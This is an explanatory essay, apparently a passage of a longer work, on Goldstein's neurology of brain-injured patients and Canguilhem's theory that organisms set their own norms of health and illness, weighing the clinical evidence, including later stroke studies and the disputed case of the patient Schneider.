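# Goldstein and Canguilhem on the organism as a maker of its own norms

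## What did Goldstein and Canguilhem set out to explain?

Kurt Goldstein (1878–1965) was a German neurologist who treated people with brain injuries. Georges Canguilhem (1904–1995) was a French philosopher who trained in medicine in his thirties. Both wanted to know what makes a living being healthy or ill, and neither accepted that comparing it with the average member of its species could answer the question. Goldstein came to the problem through his patients. Canguilhem took over several of Goldstein's ideas and developed them into a general theory of what "normal" means in biology and medicine. Its central claim is that an organism makes its own norms, where a norm is a standard by which a state or a way of acting counts as better or worse for that organism.

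### The neurologist and his patients

Goldstein took his medical degree at Breslau in 1903. During his training he assisted Carl Wernicke, who had linked one form of aphasia (the loss of language through brain damage) to one region of the brain. Wernicke practised the localising style of neurology, in which the neurologist identifies a deficit and then looks for the damaged place that accounts for it. Goldstein then learned neuropathology from Ludwig Edinger in Frankfurt.

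Goldstein had many deficits to explain among soldiers who suffered brain injuries in the First World War. *Kurt Goldstein*, a short biography from the University at Buffalo, reports that he directed a Frankfurt clinic from 1916 and a military hospital for these soldiers during the war. According to the publisher's description of the 1995 edition of his book *The Organism*, he concluded that the biology and medicine of his day could explain neither the effects of these injuries nor how remarkably some of the men adjusted to them, even if only by limiting themselves to a narrower range of activities they could still manage.

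That adjustment makes it hard for a physician to say in what sense the patient has recovered, if the lesion is permanent and he still cannot do things he once did easily. He has not recovered by comparison with the average man of his age, and never will. Yet he is plainly better off than in the weeks when ordinary tasks threw him into the anxious disorganisation that Goldstein called the catastrophic reaction. Distinguishing the two conditions therefore requires a standard other than the average.

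Goldstein later moved to Berlin, where he directed the Moabit Hospital and held a professorship, until antisemitism drove him out of Germany in 1933. In Amsterdam, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, he dictated his main book in about six weeks. It came out in 1934 as *Der Aufbau des Organismus* ("The Structure of the Organism"). He was working in New York by the time the English version, *The Organism*, appeared in 1939.

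### The philosopher who studied medicine

Canguilhem had a conventional start for a French philosopher. He entered the École Normale Supérieure in 1924, in the same year as Jean-Paul Sartre and Raymond Aron, and taught philosophy in secondary schools after military service. While teaching in Toulouse, he also began to study medicine. *Canguilhem* (Elden, 2019) reports that he later said he wanted practical experience in addition to what he had learned from books.

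After the French surrender of 1940, Canguilhem refused to go on teaching under the Vichy regime. The following year he took over a philosophy post at the University of Strasbourg, whose faculty was in exile in Clermont-Ferrand because of the German occupation of Alsace. There he taught a course on "Norms and the Normal" and finished his doctoral thesis in medicine, which he defended in 1943. He also belonged to the Resistance, for which he organised a field hospital in the Auvergne and evacuated it under attack. Elden calls the war the only period in which Canguilhem practised as a physician, and finds the political stakes of the thesis in it.

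Canguilhem modestly titled his thesis an "essay on some problems concerning the normal and the pathological". In 1966 he reissued it with further essays as *Le normal et le pathologique*, which philosophers now cite as *The Normal and the Pathological*. Carolyn Fawcett's English translation, *On the Normal and the Pathological* (1978), included an introduction by Michel Foucault, whose own thesis on madness Canguilhem had sponsored. The original thesis is mainly about organisms, while the essays added twenty-three years later have much more to do with societies.

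Canguilhem's second main text on this subject is *Knowledge of Life* (1952), a collection of essays and lectures on the philosophy of biology. One of the essays shares its title with his book *The Normal and the Pathological*. In the essay, he discusses how to tell the normal from the pathological in a single patient, and remarks that no author is as instructive on this point as Goldstein.

### Two meanings of "normal"

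Xavier Bichat, a French anatomist, observed in 1801 that there is a pathology of living things but no pathological astronomy or hydraulics. If a planet departs from its predicted orbit, the prediction is wrong, and there is nothing wrong with the planet. A physician, however, has to call some conditions of the body normal and others diseased, and to act on the difference. Canguilhem opens his essay by noting that these terms are unclear. It is not obvious, for example, whether the pathological is the same as the abnormal, or whether colour blindness is pathological in the way that angina is.

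Much of the confusion comes from the word "normal", which has two meanings. It can describe a fact about a population, namely the mean of some measurement and the deviations from it that people consider insignificant. It can also express a value judgment, in which case the normal state is the one things ought to be in.

Suppose the mean resting pulse in a town is 70 beats a minute and hardly anyone's is below 50. Two men each have a pulse of 45. One has run long distances every day for years and climbs hills easily. The other feels faint when he climbs stairs because his heart's natural pacemaker is failing. Their pulses are equally abnormal statistically, but the runner's is normal in the evaluative sense because it is as it ought to be for him, while the other man's is not. Explanations of Canguilhem often use the example of a runner. Emiliano Sfara, a scholar quoted by Medical Xpress (2023),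 uses it to show how an organism reaches a normal state by adapting its own operating rules in its practical dealings with the outside world.

A person can also have an average pulse while ill. If an infection raises the runner's resting pulse to 70, it exactly matches the town's average even though he is sick.

A competent cardiologist would not diagnose either man from the mean alone. She would first ask both men about fainting, breathlessness and exercise. This supports the argument, because her questions are about what a slow pulse does to the man who has it, and the mean only prompts her to ask them. In the essay *The Normal and the Pathological*, Canguilhem says that a divergent pulse, blood pressure or metabolic rate is not in itself pathological, but that it can become so at a moment he admits is very hard to determine objectively and in advance.

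Averages are still useful. Canguilhem thought that the evaluative sense underlies the statistical one, because successful ways of living persist and spread, and in time become common. The town's mean of 70 partly reflects how its people live, and it would drop if they all took up running. The mean is therefore evidence of norms that people already live by, so it cannot be the source of those norms.

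Canguilhem blamed the repeated confusion of the two meanings on an old habit of treating individuals as imperfect copies of a type. Claude Bernard, the nineteenth-century physiologist, held that nature has an ideal type for everything and never realises it. Someone who believes this will see the mean as an estimate of the type, and each individual's divergence from it as a small failure. Canguilhem replied that if the truth is in the type and reality is always outside it, we cannot use knowledge of the type to understand anything real. Bernard himself had conceded that there is no medicine of the human species, because a physician always treats an individual.

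Without the type, the evaluation needs another source. In *A Vital Rationalist*, an English selection from his writings, Canguilhem argues that medicine aims at a state of the body because the sick person already regards it as normal, rather than that we call the state normal because medicine aims at it. Medicine exists, he thinks, because living human beings find some of their own states bad and struggle against them, and the physician's judgement comes afterwards. A critic can accept everything said about the two pulses and still hold that we should judge between them by a standard that is neither an average nor the patient's own, such as the biological function of the heart.

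### Milieu

Goldstein and Canguilhem used the word *milieu* for surroundings as they matter to a particular organism, in contrast to the physical environment, which an outsider can measure without knowing who lives there. A runner and a man with a failing heart may live in the same town, with the same hills and stairs, but the runner hardly notices the stairs, while climbing them is the worst part of the other man's day.

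The idea owes much to Jakob von Uexküll, who studied animal behaviour and used the German word *Umwelt* for the features of an animal's surroundings that it can perceive and act upon. Two species in the same meadow have different *Umwelten*, and neither includes everything a physicist would find there. Dal Pozzolo (2024), in *Santé et pathologie au prisme du milieu*, argues that Goldstein inherited this concept from Uexküll, reworked it, and based his thinking about health and disease on it.

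Canguilhem writes that a branch, not the laws of elasticity, holds up a bird, and that a fox eats a hen's egg, not the chemistry of albumin. He accepts the chemistry, but argues that a description that includes only molecules and laws has no fox in it, and so nothing for which an egg could be food or a winter could be hard. Such a description therefore leaves out health and disease too.

It follows, for Canguilhem, that neither an environment nor a bodily structure is normal in itself. Only the relation between them can be normal or abnormal. This is why the two men could not be judged normal or abnormal from the number 45 alone. The notion of milieu also applies to Goldstein's soldiers, who had withdrawn to a few manageable activities. Each had come to live in a *shrunken milieu*, a reduced range of situations in which he could still act in an ordered way.

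### Following a norm and setting one

Canguilhem stresses that the Latin *norma* means a carpenter's square. In a passage quoted in the Keywords entry *Normal*, he describes a norm as something that serves to square and to straighten, and that imposes a requirement on an existence. In the 1966 essays in *Le normal et le pathologique*, he contrasts such a requirement, which can go unmet, with a law of nature, which necessitates its effect. His example, from the thesis extracts in *The Normal and the Pathological* (2000), is a body that has stopped excreting its wastes and is slowly poisoning itself. Every step of the poisoning obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, so something has gone wrong only in relation to the norm, which he identifies with the organism's own activity.

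Philosophers ordinarily call a judgement "normative" if it measures a fact against a norm, as when a physician compares a patient's blood sugar with a reference value. Canguilhem regarded this use as secondary, because somebody or something must first have established the norm. In what he called the fullest sense of the word, "normative" describes whatever establishes norms. He thought living beings have this power, which he called *vital normativity*, or norm-setting.

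The difference between following a norm and setting one shows up when circumstances change. Canguilhem gives the example of a person with low blood pressure who lives normally up to about fifteen hundred feet but cannot live high in the mountains. At home, his body follows its norms as steadily as his neighbour's does. He doesn't have to move, but anyone may someday have to, and in the mountains the neighbour's body would settle into a new way of working while his would not. He lacks the ability to change to another norm, and measurements taken at home may not reveal this. Canguilhem says that sick people in general still have a norm, but are sick because they can tolerate only one and so cannot be normative.

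An organism can set a norm without deciding to. Canguilhem denied that he was attributing human purposes to cells, and described life as taking up a position of value that may be quite unconscious. It is fair to ask whether one can speak of value where nobody is conscious of it, and much of the later dispute over his theory is about this question.

Goldstein and Canguilhem both held that what is normal for a living being depends on its own relation to its milieu, not on an average. On this view, health is the ability to adopt new norms when conditions change, and illness is life under narrower norms in a smaller milieu. Goldstein reached this thesis through his clinical work, and Canguilhem extended it to all living things, including the amoeba.

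## What did Goldstein observe in people with brain injuries?

Goldstein spent years retraining young soldiers with head wounds, and he came to distrust the usual way of examining them, in which an examiner set a series of tasks, marked each answer plus or minus, and inferred the damage from the minuses. Goldstein thought this ignored most of the evidence. He also wanted to know how a patient arrived at an answer, what state he was in while he worked, and how he behaved when nobody was testing him. *Functional Disturbances in Brain Damage* (Goldstein, 1974), a chapter for psychiatrists published nine years after his death, describes what he learned this way.

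### Ordered behaviour and the catastrophic reaction

A patient working on a task he can manage looks calm and animated, and he cooperates with the examiner. When the examiner gives him another task that he cannot do, though it may seem just as simple, he changes colour, becomes agitated and starts to fumble. He may turn unfriendly, evasive or even aggressive. Goldstein thought such a patient looked very much like a person in a state of anxiety.

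Goldstein called the patient's state during success an ordered condition, and the breakdown after failure a catastrophic reaction. In the ordered condition, a patient's performances are coordinated. His eyesight is steady, he holds himself upright, and he speaks and acts in ways that suit the situation. In some patients, Goldstein could deliberately produce the catastrophic reaction by setting a task he already knew was beyond them. This is good evidence that the failure causes the breakdown and doesn't merely coincide with it.

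One failure then leads to others. Suppose a man can add small numbers but not large ones, and the examiner gives him a sum that is too hard. While the catastrophic reaction lasts, however long that is, he will also fail at the small sums he did easily ten minutes earlier. An examiner who continues down the list will record a series of failures and greatly overestimate how much ability the man has lost.

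Goldstein had described the bodily side of these reactions much earlier. Stahnisch (2015), in *Kurt Goldsteins Konzeption der neurologischen »Katastrophenreaktionen« aus heutiger Perspektive*, quotes a 1925 paper in which Goldstein listed immobility, confusion, unconsciousness and disturbances of heartbeat and breathing. He compared such reactions to an animal shedding a limb, where losing a part spares the whole organism a catastrophe. He thought sick people have so many of these reactions because illness has altered the organism's relation to the outside world, so that it can no longer cope with events a healthy organism handles easily.

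Even a tiny failure could have this effect. A healthy person who gives up on a newspaper puzzle knows it doesn't matter, but Goldstein thought his patients could not tell dangerous failures from harmless ones, so every failure put them in danger.

Goldstein did not think, however, that patients broke down because they noticed they had failed. Many could not explain what they were doing or, when he asked afterwards, say whether something had frightened them. He concluded that the catastrophic reaction is part of the organism's objective situation in failure, not a conscious response to it. This inference is weak, although the rest of his account does not depend on it. Someone who cannot report an experience may still have had it, and elsewhere in the same chapter Goldstein describes patients who do realize they have got a task wrong.

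Fatigue followed a similar pattern. Goldstein saw patients become less tired as a session went on if the hard tasks came first and the easy ones later, so their tiredness did not depend only on how long they had worked. He concluded that fatigue was often an early sign of a catastrophic reaction, and he advised examiners to change the task when they saw it.

### The abstract attitude

Many of the failures puzzled Goldstein because they were inconsistent. A patient would do something well in the morning and be unable to do what looked like the same thing in the afternoon. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka described the same difficulty in a 1939 draft (Koffka, 2025). He wrote that a test that reveals a symptom under one set of conditions may fail to reveal it under another, or may bring out a completely unexpected one. He thought the literature on frontal lobe damage was full of such contradictions.

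Goldstein distinguished two attitudes that a person can take to a situation. In the concrete attitude, we respond directly to what is in front of us, as when we enter a dark room and turn on the light. In the abstract attitude, we step back from the immediate situation and consider it in more general terms, as when we leave the light off because another person may be asleep in the room. Healthy people switch between the two all the time. Goldstein held that patients with severe frontal or widespread cortical damage had lost much of the abstract attitude, and that this one loss accounted for many of their symptoms.

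Two patients may both score a minus when asked to name a common object, but for different reasons. One cannot find the word because the injury has damaged his ordinary speech mechanisms. The other still has the word and will use it when he is absorbed in a situation where it belongs, but he cannot produce it as a name, because naming requires him to take the abstract attitude. Goldstein used the term "fallacy of effect" for inferring the underlying damage from the result alone, and he blamed this mistake for many failures of retraining.

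Goldstein took one example from the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson. When asked to say "no", one of Jackson's patients replied that he could not say "no", but he could not repeat the word on request. One of Goldstein's own patients could not act out being angry with someone, and laughed in confusion when the examiners showed him how. When something really did make him angry, he showed it in his face and fists like anyone else.

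Goldstein also used a test with two small sticks. The examiner lays them out as an angle that opens downwards, takes them away, and asks the patient to make the figure again. The patient does this correctly, but cannot do it when the same angle opens upwards. He explains that the first figure looked like a roof, while the second means nothing to him. He sees nothing in common between the two figures, although they are the same angle in different positions.

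This kind of explanation risks being circular. If a patient's success is always taken to show that he found the task concrete, and his failure to show that he found it abstract, then no result could count against the theory. The stick test partly avoids this problem, because the patient's remark about the roof is evidence, separate from his score, of how he saw the figure. It would be better still to predict, before the test, which shapes a given patient will manage.

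Goldstein made one claim that can be checked in this way. Other clinicians said that such patients could cope with familiar situations but not with new ones. He replied that they also fail in familiar situations that require the abstract attitude, and succeed in new ones that do not. For example, a patient may be able to recite the numbers and the days of the week, but not to switch from one series to the other when asked. Both series are very familiar, so novelty cannot explain the failure. Neuropsychologists today would probably describe much of this as a failure of executive function, which they would divide into several abilities where Goldstein saw only one.

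Goldstein wrote that retraining could not bring back the abstract attitude, and that only an improvement in the brain damage could. Any other improvement in these men therefore had to come about in some other way.

### How patients avoid breaking down

Goldstein noticed that after a while even severely injured patients had fewer catastrophic reactions. He tested them again and found that their mental capacities had not improved. He reasoned that either the patients had learned to bear failure, or they were failing less often because they faced fewer tasks they could not do.

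Goldstein observed that, in their daily lives, people with brain injuries avoided company and kept busy, as far as possible, with things they did well, even when these had no particular significance for them. Unoccupied time was risky because something unexpected might happen, whereas someone absorbed in a familiar task hardly noticed what was going on around him.

They were also extraordinarily tidy. They kept each possession in a definite place and did things at fixed times, which they recognised by an event that always happened at that hour or by the position of the hands on a clock. This order would help someone without the abstract attitude. A healthy man whose razor is missing considers where else it could be, and changes his plans if he has to. The patient cannot solve that kind of problem, so he prevents it by always putting the razor back in the same place.

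Goldstein wrote that a patient with a brain injury apparently lives in a modified environment, with far fewer dangerous tasks. The hospital ward has not changed, but the patient now acts in only a few of the situations it offers, and in those his behaviour is ordered. This clinical finding underlies the idea of a shrunken milieu, which Canguilhem later took up in his own theory of illness.

The milieu could shrink in ways the patient did not arrange. In hospital, one man never mentioned his wife and children, had nothing to say when the staff asked about them, and was indifferent to the suggestion that he write to them. On visits home, he was kind and affectionate and took an interest in the family's affairs. Back in hospital, he smiled with embarrassment at questions about them and seemed estranged from them again. Goldstein's explanation was that the man's affection was intact but now depended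 on his family being there, because he could not imagine his home when he was away from it.

This kind of life has obvious drawbacks. A patient Goldstein calls Mr. A. had relied on a close friend for years. One day the friend invited him to the cinema. Mr. A. declined because he had already seen the film, and the friend went with another man. When the friend came back, Mr. A. was greatly agitated and would not speak to him, and no explanation had any effect. From then on he treated his friend as an enemy. Goldstein thought that Mr. A. could not put himself in his friend's place or bear the tension, and so ended the tension in the only way he could. Goldstein also wrote that such patients felt relief when tension ended, but never seemed to enjoy anything.

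A sceptic could explain the same behaviour by a loss of initiative instead of a need for protection. Goldstein himself noted that frontal damage often leaves people without initiative, and a man without initiative will stay in his room and repeat what he did yesterday. On this view, the narrow life and the rarity of breakdowns are separate effects of the injury and its aftermath. The chapter lacks the figures needed to rule this out, such as how many patients became tidy or whether the tidiest had the fewest breakdowns. Goldstein did not object to statistics, but he thought they added little where the deviations he cared about were differences of kind.

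### Symptoms as attempted solutions

Unlike Wernicke and other neurologists who tied symptoms to particular areas of the brain, Goldstein came to think that many symptoms are the whole injured organism's attempts to cope with the demands on it.

Goldstein's argument is clearest in cases of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control balance. A patient with an injury on one side of it falls, veers when he walks, and feels generally unwell. After some time he improves, although special examination shows the same damage as before. By then he has taken up a new posture without noticing, such as holding his head tilted. If the physician straightens the head, the old disorder returns at once, and the head then tilts again without any effort by the patient. Goldstein inferred that the tilt, which an observer comparing the patient with other people would count as a symptom,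 was helping to keep him in order. He called it the new *preferred* condition.

This is better evidence than the observations about tidiness because the physician intervenes. The disorder returns when he removes the supposed solution and goes away when the solution comes back. The case also gave Goldstein a rule for telling the two sorts of abnormality apart. If removing an abnormality throws the whole person into disorder, that abnormality is part of the person's adjustment. So a physician may harm a patient by making him more like the average, and has to look for the standard of ordered functioning in that one patient.

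Goldstein extended the argument to *perseveration*, in which a patient goes on repeating an earlier response. A man with some difficulty in arithmetic answers promptly when the problems are within his capacity. If one is too hard, he may break down and not answer, or he may repeat his last correct result. If the next problem is easy, he stops repeating himself and answers it correctly. A fixed defect of rigidity wouldn't appear and disappear with the difficulty of the problem. Goldstein concluded that the patient clings to a response that once worked because it is his best protection against a catastrophic reaction.

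The evidence is mixed. Elsewhere in the chapter, Goldstein explains perseveration much more mechanically: excitation in damaged nerve tissue spreads too far and lasts too long, so a word the patient has grasped with great difficulty persists. Each account may be true of different cases. If so, the repetition alone doesn't show whether it protects the patient, and each case needs something like the test with the tilted head.

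Goldstein was equally cautious when a symptom looked impressive. His former student Walther Riese had described a highly educated scientist whose speech became solemn, poetic and almost Shakespearean after a brain injury. Riese thought the disease had released something noble in him. Goldstein doubted it, pointing out that such phrases came out fast and without planning. He suspected that the patient was seizing on any remnant of his old vocabulary to escape the distress of having no answer. One of Goldstein's own patients had told him, "If one is asked, one has to answer."

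### Losing half the field of vision

A larger brain injury is not always harder to live with, so symptoms must depend on more than the amount of damage. Goldstein's best-known evidence for this comes from vision. The primary visual cortex on each side of the brain serves the opposite half of the visual field. Macmillan's *The Visual Brain in Action*, a textbook chapter, explains that complete destruction of this area in the left hemisphere leaves a person blind to everything on the right. This condition, called hemianopia, affects both eyes.

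We normally see best at the centre of the visual field, because light from whatever we look at falls on the fovea, a small pit in the retina that gives the sharpest vision. In complete hemianopia, the border between sight and blindness runs through this centre. A patient with no vision on the right therefore sees only half of a face when he looks straight at it. His point of clearest vision used to be surrounded by things he could see, but now lies at the edge of what he can see.

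In *The Organism*, Goldstein reported that many of these patients nevertheless got on surprisingly well. They had begun to turn their eyes slightly, so that what they were looking at fell on a spot within the part of the retina that still served them. This spot became the new centre of their vision. Things seen there appeared to be straight ahead and were clearer than things seen with the old fovea, and the rest of the scene was arranged around them. Wilhelm Fuchs, who studied such patients in Frankfurt, called the new centre a pseudofovea. Gelb cited Fuchs's study in *Über eine eigenartige Sehstörung („Dysmorphopsie“)* in connection with one of his three patients.

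Goldstein's key comparison was between patients who had lost all vision in one half of the visual field and patients for whom that half was dim but not blind. Those with complete loss could no longer see properly in the old way, and their vision reorganised around a new centre. Those with partial loss had more sight left but did not develop a new centre. They could still see passably by looking straight at things, and they went on doing so despite the disturbance that the weak half caused.

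Goldstein saw the same contrast in Anton's symptom, in which a patient is unaware of a severe disability such as paralysis of one side. It occurs particularly when the loss is total. A man who can still move the bad leg a little usually knows something is wrong with it. Goldstein rejected the word "denial" because it suggests the patient half-knowingly refuses the truth. He thought the organism had reorganised itself around the capacities it still had, and that the defect was not apparent within this new arrangement.

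The visual cases are evidence against inferring a disability from the size of a lesion alone. They are weaker evidence that the whole organism makes the adjustment, because a purely visual explanation works nearly as well. When fixating with the old fovea cuts every object in half, small eye movements immediately improve the picture, and the patient learns to make them. When the old fovea still gives the best available picture, the patient gains nothing by moving the eyes. This is an adjustment to a need, as Goldstein said, but the visual system and the eye muscles might achieve it by themselves.

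### The patient Schneider

The most famous of these patients was Schneider. According to Stahnisch, he was a 24-year-old miner when, in 1915, a splinter from a mine injured the back and side of his brain. Goldstein studied him with the psychologist Adhémar Gelb. The two wrote sixteen papers together, according to the University at Buffalo biography. They reported that Schneider could see but could not recognise shapes, pictures or symbols by sight. They called this "mind-blindness" and attributed it to a failure to form visual wholes.

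Schneider could still read. Gelb and Goldstein found that he traced the letters with tiny movements of his head and hand, and recognised them from the movements. If they stopped him from moving, he could no longer read. He seemed to have found a way around his defect, and to be unaware that other people read differently. He could also easily grasp his nose but could not point to it on request, which fitted the distinction between concrete and abstract attitudes well. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty later made Schneider a central example in *Phenomenology of Perception*.

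Schneider's case may have fitted the theory too well. The German neurologists Eberhard Bay and Richard Jung each examined him again in the 1940s. He had been managing everyday life well, and Bay denied that he had ever had mind-blindness of the kind Gelb and Goldstein described. Georg Goldenberg reviewed the original reports in *Goldstein and Gelb's Case Schn.* (2003) and argued that Schneider's performances owed a great deal to his examiners' expectations. Gelb and Goldstein were enthusiastic and examined him for years, so he had every opportunity to learn which responses interested them.

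Jonathan Marotta and Marlene Behrmann replied in *Patient Schn* (2004). They compared the original findings with those from more recent patients who have trouble recognising objects by sight, and concluded that the description was credible. The later examinations also cannot show what Schneider was like in 1916, because he had had 25 years to recover or to perfect his workarounds. But the reply establishes only that a man could have had such symptoms, not that Schneider had all of them. The symptoms that the critics find hardest to believe are also the ones that fit the theory most neatly.

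It would be unwise to base anything important on Schneider. The evidence for the catastrophic reaction does not depend on him, because Goldstein reported it in many patients and other clinicians have seen it since. But the doubt about expectation still applies to some extent, because Goldstein chose the tasks, judged whether the patient was in an ordered state, and decided what the behaviour was for. Nobody ignorant of the theory made the same judgements independently.

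### Catastrophic reactions after stroke

Later researchers measured how often the catastrophic reaction occurred, mostly in people who had had strokes. In *Emotional Behavior and Hemispheric Side of the Lesion* (1972), Guido Gainotti compared 80 patients with left-hemisphere damage and 80 with right-hemisphere damage. Outbursts of anxiety, tears or anger during testing were more common after left-sided damage, especially in patients with aphasia. Patients with right-sided damage were more often indifferent to their failures. This is what one would expect if the reaction comes from repeatedly trying and failing to speak, and it agrees with Goldstein's observation that the task sets off the breakdown. But failure alone is not enough to cause the reaction, because the indifferent patients failed too.

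Sergio Starkstein and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Reaction after Cerebrovascular Lesions* (1993), devised a rating scale and applied it to 62 consecutive patients with recent strokes. Twelve of them, or 19 per cent, had the reaction. It was strongly associated with major depression, and the researchers suggested that it might mark a particular type of depression after stroke. In *Catastrophic Reaction in Acute Stroke* (2001), Antonio Carota and colleagues found the reaction in only twelve of 326 people who had just had a first stroke, or about 4 per cent. They instead linked it to aphasia, describing it in their subtitle as a reflex behaviour in aphasic patients.

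Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between rates of 19 and 4 per cent. The two teams used different criteria and different samples, and a scale that adds up signs of anxiety and sadness will tend to pick out depressed people. We cannot infer from either figure how common the reaction was among Goldstein's patients, who were mostly young men with wounds from shells and bullets, and whom he followed for much longer. The stroke studies establish that the reaction occurs outside Goldstein's clinic and affects a minority of patients, but not whether it is a response to failure as such, a sign of depression, or something specific to the loss of language.

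None of the three studies was designed to test Goldstein's claims about what follows a breakdown. They do not measure whether a breakdown over one task worsens the patient's performance on others, or whether the patient later becomes tidy and withdrawn. Most importantly, they do not test his claim that a narrower life protects the patient. To test it, researchers would have to follow patients for months, recording their range of activities and number of breakdowns, to see whether narrowing their activities reduces the breakdowns. They would also need to help some patients widen their activities again and compare them with patients who kept to their routines.

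Goldstein's experience suggests that keeping to a routine might not always be best for the patient. A patient who came to trust his physician could learn to bear his failures. When he did, he found that his dealings with other people improved, and he gave up some of his safeguards. His narrow life had protected him, but once he had help he no longer needed all of that protection.

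## What makes a state normal for one particular organism?

Goldstein used the term *individual norm* for the standard of ordered functioning that belongs to one organism, such as his patient with the tilted head. He explained the theory mainly in the chapter of *The Organism* on norm, health and disease.

### Comparing the organism with itself

Goldstein thought a norm should help us understand concrete individual cases, as Canguilhem reports in *The Normal and the Pathological*. An average does this badly. In *The Organismic Approach*, a late text on psychotherapy, Goldstein (1974) calls a departure from the average an anomaly and notes that someone with one may neither look nor feel sick. He becomes sick if the condition throws him into disorder, so that he can no longer realise his nature's capacities well enough for life to seem worth living.

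Goldstein rejected not only averages but also the ideal type, a picture of the perfect human being against which a physician might measure his patients. Since no patient would match this picture, the physician would have to get it from his general view of the world, and he would then apply it to all his patients alike. Goldstein preferred the view of the German physician Louis Grote that each person is the measure of his own normality. But elsewhere in *The Organism* he ranks living beings by how well organised and how rich in content their lives are, which looks very much like measuring them against a type.

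We can compare an organism with itself in the same situation at different times, or across different situations. Suppose a woman has slept five hours a night since she was twenty and works well on it. If she begins to need eight hours and is still tired by noon, her physician has reason to look for an illness, even though eight hours is about average. The physician might also ask how she copes with a late night or an unusually busy week, since an illness may not show until she faces extra demands.

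However, the individual norm can't be only what is usual for a person, because people also get used to being ill. Goldstein needed a way to tell which of an organism's usual states are right for it.

### Preferred behaviour and constants

One of Goldstein's examples is pointing. If you ask someone to point at an object slightly to one side, he moves only his arm. If the object is further round, he turns his trunk as well, so that his arm and body stay at roughly the same angle. He could point with his arm alone, but it would be less comfortable and less accurate. Goldstein used the term *preferred behaviour* for the few ways of doing something that an organism keeps returning to, out of all those possible. "Preferred" does not imply that the organism chooses them or is aware of them.

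Goldstein used the term *constants* for the counterparts of preferred behaviour inside the body, the levels to which an organism returns after a disturbance, such as its usual blood pressure, muscle tone or blood sugar. Constants also include sensory thresholds and the time a process normally takes. Corsi (2012), in *Organismic Self-Regulation in Kurt Goldstein's Holistic Approach*, explains that Goldstein derived them from what he considered a basic biological law, that when a stimulus changes an organism's level of excitation, the organism brings that level back to an "adequate" average in an "adequate" time. Corsi compares this with homeostasis, which the physiologist Walter Cannon used to explain how the body keeps its temperature and blood chemistry steady.

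An adequate level is one at which this organism, as a whole, can do what it needs to do, so we can't find it by measuring one function in isolation. Goldstein warned that an experimenter can get a perfectly steady reading in the laboratory at the expense of performances essential to the animal. An animal strapped to a table may have a very regular pulse, but its pulse in ordinary life may be different.

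Goldstein therefore proposed testing whether a value or posture is a genuine constant by checking whether the rest of the organism is in an ordered condition when it occurs. The tilted head passes because the patient's walking and general well-being improve with it. A cramped hand that always returns to the same position would fail if the cramp made everything else the person did harder.

The organism's surroundings, or milieu, have to suit it too. Goldstein called a milieu adequate if the organism can meet its demands while using its capacities. Whether a milieu is adequate depends on the organism's condition, so an injury can make an unchanged milieu inadequate. We therefore can't list a patient's constants once and expect them to hold wherever he lives.

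### Recovery as a new order

Many of Goldstein's patients improved even though they could never return to their earlier values, so recovery cannot be defined as a return to a fixed set of normal values. In a passage of *The Organism* that Corsi quotes, Goldstein describes recovery as a new state of ordered functioning, based on a new relation between the performances the patient has kept and those the injury has impaired. The patient moves "in the direction of a new individual norm". Some of his constants may now be different, and a physician who forces them back to their old values may cause new disorder.

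Goldstein also applied this to ordinary medicine. He observed that physicians had learned not to fight every fever, because a raised temperature can be part of how the body recovers, and he thought they should sometimes regard raised blood pressure in the same way. This advice is still reasonable for fever but not for chronic high blood pressure. A patient may feel well for years before having a stroke, and drug trials since the 1960s have shown that treatment makes strokes less likely. An organism can settle on a constant that is slowly damaging it, so the order a physician sees today is only limited evidence that the constant is good for the patient.

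A patient's behaviour can also be ordered without his being fully healthy. When a patient with a brain injury reaches a new balance between his damaged functions and a smaller milieu, Goldstein calls him "healthier" and says he feels healthier, but denies that he is normal, because he has lost capacities. So Goldstein judges recovery both by how ordered the patient's behaviour has become and by how much of his nature he can still realise, and a patient can do very well on the first measure but badly on the second.

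Goldstein assumes that such a patient would not think his life worth living if he understood how restricted it was. His injury prevents him from understanding, and telling him may bring on another catastrophic reaction. This assumption is awkward for a theory in which each individual is his own measure. The patient is content, but Goldstein finds his life too small compared with what he could do before. Goldstein may well be right about him, but the standard is now the patient's earlier self, or perhaps what his physician imagines he would say.

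### The drive to realise one's nature

Goldstein called the capacities that matter most to a particular organism its *essential nature*. He believed that every organism tends to realise these capacities in harmony with one another, and called this tendency self-actualisation or self-realisation. With infants and animals, he preferred to speak of realising "the particular nature", because the word "self" fits only a being that has one.

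Abraham Maslow and others in American psychology developed Goldstein's idea of self-actualisation into a theory of personal growth. Moya Diez (2024), in *Coming to Terms with 'Self-Actualization'*, traces today's popular ideals of self-improvement partly to an American appropriation of Goldstein's concept. In Goldstein's own, more basic sense, a patient who manages to go shopping again is actualising himself, whether or not he has improved as a person.

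Goldstein held that self-actualisation is the only basic drive. His argument against separate drives for sex, aggression, safety and so on was partly about method. Mitchell (1990), in *Goldstein*, reconstructs it as a complaint about overgeneralising. The fact that people seek safety in dangerous situations gives us no good reason to infer a drive for safety that still operates when there is no danger. It is simpler to say that an organism does different things in different situations, all as part of realising its nature.

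Goldstein concluded that the drive merely to maintain one's present state is a sign of illness. A healthy organism takes on new tasks and accepts some risk in doing so, while patients with brain injuries concentrated on keeping things as they were, with every possession in its place. He thought theorists who treated self-preservation as the basis of life had mistaken a sick organism's way of living for the general rule, and he made much the same criticism of Freud's emphasis on the relief of tension.

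Goldstein drew another argument from people with chronic bodily disease. A patient with severe heart failure may accept months in bed because he expects to get better and can still do much of what matters to him. But Goldstein thought a patient might prefer death if he came to believe that his restrictions were permanent and excluded everything essential to him. This preference would be paradoxical if survival were the basic drive, but it follows from Goldstein's theory, because the patient no longer sees any way to realise his nature. The argument shows that people can value some things above survival. It is weaker against Freud, who could reply that such a person wants above all to end an unbearable tension.

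I find it hard to see, either, how much the single drive explains.

If patients who withdraw and patients who venture out are both realising their natures as best they can, we can't use that drive alone to predict which a given patient will do.

### Less freedom or more suffering

A physician can often spare a patient distress by restricting his life. Goldstein thought this was usually the right way to begin with a severely brain-injured patient, since it only speeds up a withdrawal that would happen anyway. But most patients know what they are missing. A neurotic patient, for example, may have avoided certain conflicts since childhood to protect himself from anxiety, and may find as he grows up that he can't live within these limits. According to Goldstein, he has to choose between unbearable restrictions and voluntarily accepting some conflict, suffering and anxiety.

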